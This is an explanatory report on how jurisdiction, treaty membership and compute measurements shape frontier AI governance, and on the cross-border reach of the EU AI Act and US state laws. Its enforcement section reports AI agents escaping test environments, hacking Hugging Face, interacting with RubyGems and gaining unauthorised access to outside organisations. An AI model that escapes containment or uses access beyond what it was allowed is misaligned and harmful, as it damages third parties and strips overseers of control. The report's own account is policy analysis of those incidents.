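# How to delimit jurisdictions and coalitions for frontier AI governance

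## What has to be delimited: places, companies and members

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, export controls and international agreements that apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These rules govern, for example, how companies train the models, who may buy the chips for training them, and what tests come before release. Each rule covers only some territories and companies, and an international agreement binds only the states that have joined it. Deciding what a rule should cover is difficult because one model can involve firms and machines in several countries.

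A company with its headquarters in country A might rent chips in a data centre in country B that a firm from country C owns and runs. It might train a model there and then sell access to it in country D. All four countries have at least an arguable claim in international law to regulate the training run, but only country B can send someone into the data centre.

### Who may regulate the training run

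Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over a place, person, company or activity. States once confined it almost entirely to their own territory, but claims beyond the border have become common. The United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), an annex to the 2006 report of the International Law Commission (the UN body that works on codifying international law), attributes this to causes including multinational corporations, a globalised economy and cross-border use of the Internet. A claim beyond the border is valid only if the state has some recognised connection to the conduct, and several states can have such a connection at once.

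Country B has the clearest connection, since the chips are on its soil. Under the territorial principle, B could license the data centre, limit its electricity or forbid the run. Country A can invoke the nationality principle, under which a state may regulate its own nationals, including corporations, even for what they do abroad. Country C can invoke the same principle against the data-centre firm. The United States has already legislated in this way. It enacted the CLOUD Act in 2018 after its authorities had trouble getting data that American providers stored in foreign data centres, as Heim, Fist and colleagues recount in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024).

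Country D has neither the chips nor the firms, but it can rely on the effects doctrine, under which a state may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect inside its territory. States have used the doctrine most in competition law. Germany's statute, for instance, covers restraints of competition that take effect in Germany even if they result from acts elsewhere. Some AI laws work similarly. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), California's AI laws apply based on where the users are, regardless of where the company is registered or headquartered. One of them, SB 942, covers AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users. Still, a sale in D is a firmer link to the product than to the training run. D can plausibly set conditions for what enters its market, but its claim to regulate how a company trained the model in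 B, months earlier, is much more open to dispute.

A country outside all four might try the protective principle, which covers conduct abroad that threatens a state's fundamental national interests. According to the United Nations annex, relying on this principle and on the effects doctrine in criminal law has been more controversial than relying on territory or nationality.

Lawyers distinguish the authority to make a rule (prescriptive jurisdiction), to decide cases under it (adjudicative jurisdiction) and to secure compliance with it (enforcement jurisdiction). The classic ruling is the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose after a French ship collided with a Turkish one on the high seas and Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted a French national once the French ship reached Istanbul. The Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide discretion, within their own territory,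 to apply their laws and the jurisdiction of their courts to acts abroad. But it held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule permits it.

So A, C and D may each legislate about the training run, but only B can inspect the data centre or cut its power without another state's consent. The others have to act through what is in their own territory. A can fine the developer, C can give orders to the parent of the data-centre firm, and D can close its market. These measures may conflict with B's law. After the US Helms-Burton Act of 1996 extended American sanctions on Cuba to foreign companies, several states passed laws to protect their companies from it. B could do the same if C ordered the parent company to report on customers in B. Heim and colleagues similarly warn that if the United States alone required its cloud companies to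 report on foreign customers, the privacy conflicts could hamper those companies' business abroad.

Such overlapping claims appear to affect a substantial share of the world's computing capacity. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects but accounted for 48% of the total investment value, which the study used as a stand-in for capacity. Domestic operators accounted for 11% of the value. The market-research firm Synergy Research Group estimates that 54% of the world's capacity is inside the United States. Together, these figures imply that the US government has some legal hold on about 76% of global capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

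That number is a rough estimate, because the researchers found no operator for 36% of the investment value, public data on Chinese projects are limited, and a dollar buys more capacity in some places than in others. Richardson and colleagues also stress that a claim is not the same as control. Whether a government can compel anything depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements with the host. Even so, the estimate shows that a government that builds data centres at home for the sake of sovereignty may still share authority over them with someone else.

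### Places, companies and states

The case raises three questions about scope: which places a rule covers, which companies it covers, and which states are members of the agreement behind it. A rule can answer one of these clearly without addressing the others, though people often treat them as a single question.

A rule about places applies to any training run on chips within certain borders. A rule about companies needs a way to give each company a nationality, such as a headquarters test, which assigns a firm to the country where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The coalition's membership then determines which borders and headquarters count.

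Suppose that countries A and B agree to cap the size of training runs, while C and D stay out. If the cap applies to places, it covers a company from A that trains in B, but the company can escape by renting chips in D. If the cap applies to companies from member states, moving the run to D does not avoid it, but a rival from C may rent the same chips in B and train without limit. Applying the cap on both grounds closes both gaps, though A would then be regulating activity in D, which never agreed to any cap. A company from C that trains in D remains outside the cap in every version, and only a change in membership can bring it in.

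*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, draws on work by Hawkins and colleagues, who separate three levels of sovereignty over computing power: the territory where the chips are, the nationality of the provider, and the nationality of the chip vendor. The third level adds a fifth country to the example, the home of the firm that designed the chips. That country has usually been the United States. Every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could find chip information used American designs.

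### Why rules attach to compute

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation they perform. The unit for that amount is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A data centre's capacity is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run in total FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips could do it in under twelve days if they never idled. Some laws use a training total of about 10^25 FLOP to identify frontier models.

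Compute attracts regulators because it is physical, countable and concentrated. Chips sit in buildings with an address and an electricity supply, and an inspector can count them. Few organisations can assemble enough chips to train large general-purpose models, which takes roughly 100 times as much compute as training earlier systems, according to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025). Those that rent chips mostly use a handful of cloud companies, led by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent next. A state that can regulate these companies can have them keep records or check what AI developers claim about their training runs.

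The trained model has none of these properties. It is a file that developers can easily move across borders, and its training may be legal in one jurisdiction but not in another. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* gives a hard case. If a developer trained a model on the personal data of EU residents, the training probably violated the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. What should an EU regulator then do about someone who had no part in the training but later adapts the model for a local purpose?

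A rule that relies on compute therefore works best before or during training. After training, the chips matter only because the model has to run somewhere. Providers sell some control over where it runs. *Beyond Training* records that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lets customers confine processing to the United States or leave it global. This setting determines the territory where processing happens but does not change the provider's nationality.

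### Parties, signatories and observers

Treaty law has fairly exact terms for membership. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a party is a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. A state often signs a treaty before becoming a party. A signatory does not have to carry out the treaty's specific provisions, as Inside Justice's *Legal Obligations of Signatories and Parties to Treaties* explains, but it must in good faith avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose. A state can join after others have signed by acceding, which has the same legal effect as ratification. States that have not become parties are non-parties, or "third States" in the convention.

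An observer attends without signing, but observers' roles vary widely. The United States has observer status at the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, and it helped to draft the Council's convention on AI. According to Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, it also asked that the most sensitive stage of the negotiation take place behind closed doors and only among states. Other kinds of observer evidently had to leave the room.

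The same convention, a binding treaty, has members at several stages of commitment. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories on 15 June 2026, the day Albania signed. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no ratification by either. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe announced, but the Dutch database gives no date of entry into force for it. On that record, the EU is not yet a party in the strict sense, because the treaty it has consented to does not yet bind it.

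States have mostly dealt with frontier AI in a looser form, the declaration. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, governments often choose that word deliberately to indicate that they do not intend to create binding obligations, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration. But a declaration can also be a treaty, as is the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between the United Kingdom and China. Its status depends on whether the governments meant to bind themselves, which the Treaty Collection concedes can be difficult to establish. If they did not, the legal term "party" does not really apply. The governments have only put their names to a text, as in Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, and what they owe one another is a political question.

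### Membership ambiguity

Membership ambiguity is doubt about whether an actor belongs to an agreement, what class of member it is, or what membership commits it to. Each doubt can arise without the others, and recent AI initiatives include an example of each.

China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Natorski reports that around 40 states, mainly from the Global South, took part through workshops. There is no complete official list of them, so an outsider cannot tell whether a given state belongs.

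The Hiroshima AI Process has a published membership, but its members may not all support it in the same way. It began among the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, which in 2023 adopted guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. A Friends Group was added in 2024 and now includes 54 states and the EU, which support the "spirit" of the process. The list includes Kenya and Laos as well as Japan, which helped write the code.

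It can also be clear that a jurisdiction is a member but unclear what membership requires. In the same Hiroshima texts, the G7 said that different jurisdictions may carry out the actions in their own ways. Nobody doubts that Japan is a member or which class it belongs to, but that doesn't establish what Japan has to do or what would count as failing to do it.

Such doubts probably weaken an agreement. A government that holds back its own developers wants to know that its rivals are holding back theirs, and it has less reason to go first if it cannot tell whom the agreement binds, or to what. Companies may also exploit a doubtful boundary by moving work to a place whose status is unsettled. The movement of a restricted activity from members to non-parties is called leakage, and it is hard to prove when it is unclear who the non-parties are.

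But clear terms can keep states out. The United States and China both supported the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding text from the first AI safety summit in 2023. Fifteen months later, more than 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed the Paris summit's statement. According to Natorski, the United States and the United Kingdom refused because of its references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Governments that reject a non-binding text over its wording are unlikely to accept inspections of their data centres. The Paris refusals also show that a loose text does not guarantee that every state will endorse it.

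Ambiguous membership may weaken an agreement on frontier AI, or it may allow an agreement that could not otherwise exist. Counting weak agreements with vague membership would not show which is true, because governments that want little from an agreement have good reason to leave its membership vague. In such cases the vagueness results from the weakness rather than causing it. Better evidence comes from cases in which a state changed its conduct because it doubted who else was bound, and from cases in which a state joined on vague terms after refusing clear ones.

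## Which countries and regions are rich in AI compute

A compute-rich region is a country or group of countries with enough AI chips to train or serve frontier models. Any list of such regions depends on which country each chip is assigned to, because a chip's host, owner, user and designer may all be in different countries. Analysts have ranked countries by each of the four, and the rankings differ a good deal.

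### Compute North and Compute South

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map the AI compute that cloud companies rent to the public. The companies keep their chip numbers confidential, so the researchers counted cloud regions instead. A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centres, named after a nearby city, and customers must choose one when they rent chips. In October 2023 the researchers searched the websites and customer interfaces of six large providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and recorded which AI chips from Nvidia, the American market leader, customers could rent in each region. The main ones were the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2023).

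They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips. Seventeen countries had A100s or H100s, which are suitable for training large models. The researchers called this group the Compute North. It contains the United States, China and 15 others, of which only India is in the Global South. Another 13 countries, the Compute South, had nothing newer than V100s, which may be too slow for training but can still run finished models. The rest of the world has no public cloud AI compute and is called the Compute Desert.

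The categories are meant to show what a government can do with its territorial jurisdiction. A Compute North country could require an audit of the data and algorithms before a training run starts. A Compute South country can mostly control only which finished systems run on machines within its borders. In a Compute Desert country, even the finished systems run abroad.

However, a country needs only one cloud region with A100s to qualify for the North, whether that region has fifty of them or fifty thousand. Israel and Italy qualified with one region each. Taiwan is in the South because its single region offered only V100s, although the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of advanced AI chips. Finland is in the Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD chips, because the census covered only Nvidia chips in six commercial clouds.

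It also put China first, with 27 chip-equipped regions to 22 in the United States. Eight of the American regions offered H100s, while none of the Chinese ones did. The experts the researchers interviewed generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type. A count of regions can therefore show whether a country has any AI compute, but not reliably how much it has.

### Three levels of compute sovereignty

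The same team later repeated the census with nine providers, adding the European companies Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) uses this larger census to compare countries at its three levels of sovereignty: territory, provider and chip vendor.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found AI compute on the territory of 33 countries and counted 132 cloud regions with AI chips. Twenty-four of the countries had chips suitable for training, and the other nine could only run finished models.

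Far fewer countries qualify when AI hubs are counted by the provider's home country instead of by location. American companies operated 87 of the hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development*. Since only 26 of the hubs were in the United States, American companies must have run at least 61 in other countries. The EU had 27 hubs on its territory, and foreign companies must have run at least 21 of those. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres on their own territory that were run by a domestic provider. That list is probably too short, because the census left out smaller local providers.

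Only the United States and China had AI chips from domestic suppliers. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which summarises the Oxford data, attributes over 95% of the world's AI chips to American vendors. A country whose vendors dominate the market can use this position to influence countries where it has no data centres. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* cites a New York Times report that a firm in the United Arab Emirates agreed to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for Nvidia chips.

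Hawkins and colleagues argue that the relevant level depends on what a government is trying to do. The same is true of international agreements. An agreement that provides for inspections needs the states that have data centres on their territory, while one that restricts the supply of chips needs the states where the vendors are.

### Counting performance instead of places

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) measured how much computing power countries have. They looked for AI supercomputers, which they define as systems of AI chips on a single campus with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. To find them, they searched company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and a database of notable models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. They looked up each system's number and type of chips, owner and location.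 After they removed probable duplicates, planned systems and doubtful entries, 470 systems remained for the comparison of countries.

In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of the total computing performance and China about 15%. The researchers also convert other chips into H100 equivalents, which gives totals of 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the EU.

| What is counted | United States | China | EU | Source |
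|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of supercomputers on the Top500 list | 25% | 32% | 21% | Lehdonvirta and colleagues, citing the OECD |
| Cloud regions with Nvidia AI chips, October 2023 | 22 | 27 | 11 | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, later census, by location | 26 | 22 | 27 | ITPro |
| The same regions, by home of the provider | 87 | 39 | 6 (all Europe) | The Decoder |
| Known AI supercomputers, March 2025, in H100 equivalents | 850,000 | 110,000 | 50,000 | Pilz and colleagues |

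China leads on the first two measures, the EU on the third and the United States on the last two. The last row is the most informative for most questions about frontier AI, because frontier training needs a very large number of chips in one place, or in a few places with good connections between them.

But the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the national shares are accurate only if the missing capacity is distributed in roughly the same way. Pilz and colleagues think it is, because a comparison with the market-research firm IDC's estimate of total Chinese capacity suggests that the dataset covers 10–20% of that too, about the same as for the United States. Coverage could still differ between countries within that range. If the dataset covers 20% of American capacity, 10% of Chinese and 15% of everyone else's, the true shares would be about 63% for the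 United States and 25% for China. If it instead covers 10% of American capacity and 20% of Chinese, they would be about 84% and 8%. The United States has the largest share either way, but China's share is about three times as large in the first case as in the second.

### Owners and users in 2026

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the world has over 15 million H100 equivalents of AI compute, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January. The estimates start from chip sales, so they can include unannounced data centres.

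Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts their combined share at 71% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Assigning compute to the country where its owner is headquartered would therefore give the United States that 71%, plus the shares of smaller American owners such as xAI.

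Ownership seems to have become more concentrated while the chips spread to more countries. The number of countries with chips for training rose from 17 to 24 between the two Oxford censuses, though some of that increase may come from the second census covering more providers. If the trend is real, counts by territory and by owner will diverge further.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. In September 2026, Epoch began publishing separate estimates of compute use for five leading developers, including OpenAI. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the training compute of the models in Epoch's database, with data to August 2026, and finds that developers in the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The database is a selection of notable models, so it provides little information about smaller ones.

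### Malaysia by territory, owner and user

In the October 2023 census, Malaysia had one cloud region with AI chips, and the chips were V100s. That put it in the Compute South, tied for 17th place with 13 other countries.

None of the six providers was Malaysian. Counted by owner, Malaysia had no regions, like every country except the United States and China.

A developer in Kuala Lumpur could in principle rent chips in any of the 101 regions, including the American ones with H100s, and not just in Malaysia's one region. The experts in the study said that developers could usually send training work to the United States without much loss of performance. A developer in a Compute Desert country could do the same, given enough money and a willing provider. Malaysia's own region therefore hardly affects its rank if countries are ranked by their developers' access to compute.

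The gaps become much larger when someone builds a big data centre. Suppose American export rules allowed an American company to install 100,000 H100s in Malaysia and rent them all to a Chinese developer. Added to the known totals of March 2025, these chips would give Malaysia 100,000 H100 equivalents by territory, twice as many as the EU and nearly as many as China. Malaysia would still have none by owner or by user. The American total by owner would rise from 850,000 to 950,000, and the Chinese total by user would rise from 110,000 to 210,000.

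An agreement that admitted states based on who owns or uses the compute would leave Malaysia out, although only Malaysian officials could enter the data center without another state's consent. An agreement based on where the compute is located would include Malaysia but might wrongly treat it as a leading AI power.

### Why the counts are uncertain

Companies do not have to publish how much compute they own, and many prefer not to. Pilz and colleagues compared their dataset with public reports of chip holdings and found that it covered about 43% of Meta's chips but none of Apple's or Amazon's. Google uses its own chips, called TPUs, almost entirely in-house and says little about them. The first Oxford census left out TPUs, which was a large omission. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google holds around 25% of all compute sold since 2022 and that TPUs make up about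 three quarters of Google's share, or almost a fifth of the total.

In China, secrecy also has a political cause. Announcements of Chinese supercomputers around 2020 often led to American sanctions, and in 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500 list. Chinese owners also have reason to hide chips obtained illegally. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled in more than 100,000 AI chips in a single year. If each chip was about as powerful as an H100, 100,000 of them would be 9–18% of China's total capacity in early 2025, assuming that the 110,000 H100 equivalents recorded there were 10–20% of the total. Estimates from sales records do not solve this problem, because they may count a smuggled chip in its first buyer's country.

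Some analysts use electricity as a stand-in for chips, since power connections are easier to observe. The World Bank used megawatts to estimate that high-income countries had 77% of the world's co-location data centre capacity in June 2025. But co-location centres rent space to other companies for their machines, which include ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Even among AI supercomputers, newer equipment can provide two or three times as much computing power per megawatt as older equipment. Summit, the leading system in 2019, had about 270 H100 equivalents per megawatt, while Colossus, the xAI system that led in March 2025, had about 670.

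Converting chips to H100 equivalents is also a simplification. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has a seventh of the H100's raw computing power, but its fast memory lets it perform about as well on some tasks when running trained models. A country with many H20s could therefore serve many users even if it had few H100 equivalents.

Ownership is no easier to determine. Epoch AI says it attributes chips to owners without strict legal or financial criteria. That is reasonable for research, but a treaty that assigned obligations by ownership would need stricter criteria, and companies could arrange their subsidiaries and leases to avoid the obligations.

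### Fixed lists and periodic counts

The simplest way to define compute-rich states in an agreement is to name them. This avoids arguments about measurement, but the list would soon be out of date. The performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year, so a system with 5% of the leader's performance would fall below the 1% threshold in the definition used by Pilz and colleagues in about 21 months. New entrants can appear just as fast. Colossus had 200,000 chips, four times the known total for the whole EU, and a country that hosted one campus of that size would immediately rank in the upper part of the list.

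A country's share of the compute in the dataset can depend heavily on the year. China's rose from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to about 15% by March 2025. Pilz and colleagues are not sure whether the peak was real or came from gaps in their data. A negotiator who fixed national shares in early 2022 could not have known whether the 40% figure was accurate.

Countries also drop off the list. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had one cloud region with V100s in 2023, but in the later census Brazil was the only South American country with public cloud AI compute. The providers may have retired the old chips, or the researchers may have stopped treating them as relevant to AI.

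The alternative is to count at regular intervals and let membership or obligations follow the result. The counting, at least, has precedents. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, published a benchmark of national compute in 2023 and expanded it in *State of Compute Access 2024*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has worked with the Oxford researchers to turn their census into a repeatable method. According to *The geography of AI compute*, the OECD plans to automate data collection and add more providers and chip types. The method is cheap and relies on public information, but it records only which chips are available in a place, not how many.

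Data-centre operators would have to report how much compute they have. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Norway has made operators register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. If other states did the same, the figures in their registers could be added up periodically. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) suggest testing such measurements on a small scale first, and compare this to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which demonstrated that seismographs could monitor nuclear tests.

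The main objection is that states would dispute the results, with good reason. A state that expected inspections would want to fall below the threshold, while one that wanted a seat at the negotiations would want to be above it. Each could find a defensible measure that gave the result it wanted. In the example above, Malaysia could argue that the 100,000 chips were American because of their owner or Chinese because of their user. Better data would not resolve this dispute, because it would be about whether to count chips by location, owner or user.

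An agreement could prevent some of this by fixing the unit in its text before anyone knew the results. It could also require a state to be above or below the line in two consecutive counts before its status changed, so that one new data centre or one error did not move it in or out. The United States and China are rich in compute whether it is counted by territory, owner, user or vendor, although their exact shares are uncertain. Disputes would mostly concern states in the middle, whose status can depend on a single campus.

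Hidden capacity is a harder problem, even among the states with the most compute. If obligations grew with a state's measured share of compute, both China and the United States would have a reason to underreport. China already withdrew from the Top500 list, where the only stakes were publicity and the sanctions that sometimes followed. A periodic count based on national reports would need an independent check, such as chip vendors' sales records, but those would also miss smuggled chips.

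## How far AI laws reach across borders

A frontier AI law usually applies to a developer only if the developer is large enough, measured by training compute or revenue, and has some link to the territory of the state that made the law. The EU and the American states that have legislated use similar size tests. Their territorial tests differ much more. The location of the chips matters little in most territorial tests, so a company that trains a model in Malaysia may owe most of its duties to regulators in the EU and California.

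### Tests of size

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two compute thresholds for general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*. Providers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

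The Act presumes that a model above the second threshold, 10^25 FLOP, has high-impact capabilities and therefore carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

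California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP, including the compute for later fine-tuning, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains. This is ten times the EU's threshold, so the EU would presume systemic risk in a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, while California would not count it as a frontier model. Under SB 53, any company that trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer", but only those with annual gross revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers, which have heavier duties.

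Fixed thresholds like these quickly become outdated. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that today's frontier threshold will soon cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Thresholds can also miss frontier models. Many thresholds predate reasoning models, which get much of their ability from extra training after the main run, and Ball argues that those thresholds would not have captured them. He would regulate the company instead, including every model it uses internally. SB 53 partly does this with its revenue test, but the test applies only to companies that train a model above 10^26 FLOP.

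### The EU's territorial tests

Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in the legal database ETO AGORA, applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the Union market, wherever they are established and whether or not they charge. A company that builds its own model into a product on the market has placed the model there too, so the Act covers a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou that offers a free chatbot in France based on its own model.

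The Act has wider tests for AI systems. A system is a model combined with other components, such as an interface and software tools. The Act covers a system if its provider sells it or puts it into service in the EU, or if the organisation that uses it is located there. It also covers providers and users outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". For example, if a firm in São Paulo runs a system that ranks job applicants and sends the ranking to an employer in Madrid, the Act applies to the firm even if it has no staff or other customers in Europe.

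It is less clear whether the Brazilian firm must know where its output will be used. The article requires only that the output "is used" in the EU. The law firm Bird & Bird says the test covers output "intended to be used" there, a phrase that also appears in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. If the employer in Madrid had bought the ranking from a reseller unknown to the Brazilian firm, the Brazilian firm would be covered under the first wording but probably not under the second.

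Providers outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union. For general-purpose models, Article 54 requires this before they place the model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation and deals with the regulators, which gives the Commission a contact inside the EU. But a company that stays out of the EU market does not have to appoint one.

### Enforcement since August 2026

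The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict or recall them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

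So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information, which are legally binding, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included Chinese companies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

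The AI Office then faced a harder case over incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

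On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said that the companies do report incidents but that Brussels had learned of some from the press. OpenAI had failed to report a May incident in which its models escaped testing and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

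Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as already investigating the two companies. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, saying in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible. Her remarks suggest that no formal investigation had begun by then.

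### Whether the AI Act covers internal use

These incidents happened during testing, and EU officials and lawmakers disagree about whether the Act applies to testing. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement." Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase if a provider's loss of control affected the EU's internal market. But four members of the European Parliament argue that the rules do not apply to research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. One of the four, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

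The disagreement matters less for a model that later goes on sale in the EU. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) separates the duties providers have before releasing a covered model from the question of whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. The Act requires providers to manage systemic risks during development, so a release in the EU can make earlier conduct relevant. If a model never reaches the EU market, the Act may not cover it.

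Internal use can last a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it publicly. Researchers commonly assume that companies' most capable models are internal, and companies may use these models to build the next ones.

Pistillo's main argument that the Act covers such models relies on the difference between a model and a system. To have a model write code or run experiments, engineers usually connect it to tools and give it permissions, which makes it part of an AI system. The Act covers systems that their providers put into service, which it defines to include supply "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The Act could therefore treat a model as on the market even though nobody outside the company can buy it.

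But the same recital exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. According to Constantin, lawyers say the research exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach.

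Pistillo reads Article 2(6) more narrowly. He compares it with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes laboratory-scale scientific research under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. On this reading, the exemption could cover a small model trained to study how AI systems fail, but not a general-purpose model that helps build the company's next product.

His reading avoids the odd result that the Act would cover weak, specialised systems used inside companies but not the strongest general-purpose ones. But it depends heavily on a recital, which can help interpret an article but cannot override it. Even if a court accepted his reading, the Act would apply only if the system or its output were used in the EU, so a company could try to avoid it by keeping an unreleased model away from its European staff.

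### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to a California Assembly analysis, the summaries are confidential, and amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

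New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses similar size tests but has an explicit territorial one.

| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue | Link to the territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Over 10^25 FLOP | No test | Provider places the model on the Union market |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | None in the definition of a developer |
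| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. Read literally, this includes a company in Shenzhen with no staff or users in California. The definition does not mention users, although *Global AI Governance Overview* describes California's AI laws as applying based on where users are. The law's reach has mattered little in practice because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. It would matter more if California tried to fine a foreign developer.

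### Federal pre-emption and the constitutional objection

State AI laws could lose their force in two main ways. Congress could pre-empt them (displace them with a federal statute), or a court could find them unconstitutional.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directing officials to draft legislation to pre-empt those laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act would stand unless Congress or a court acted against them.

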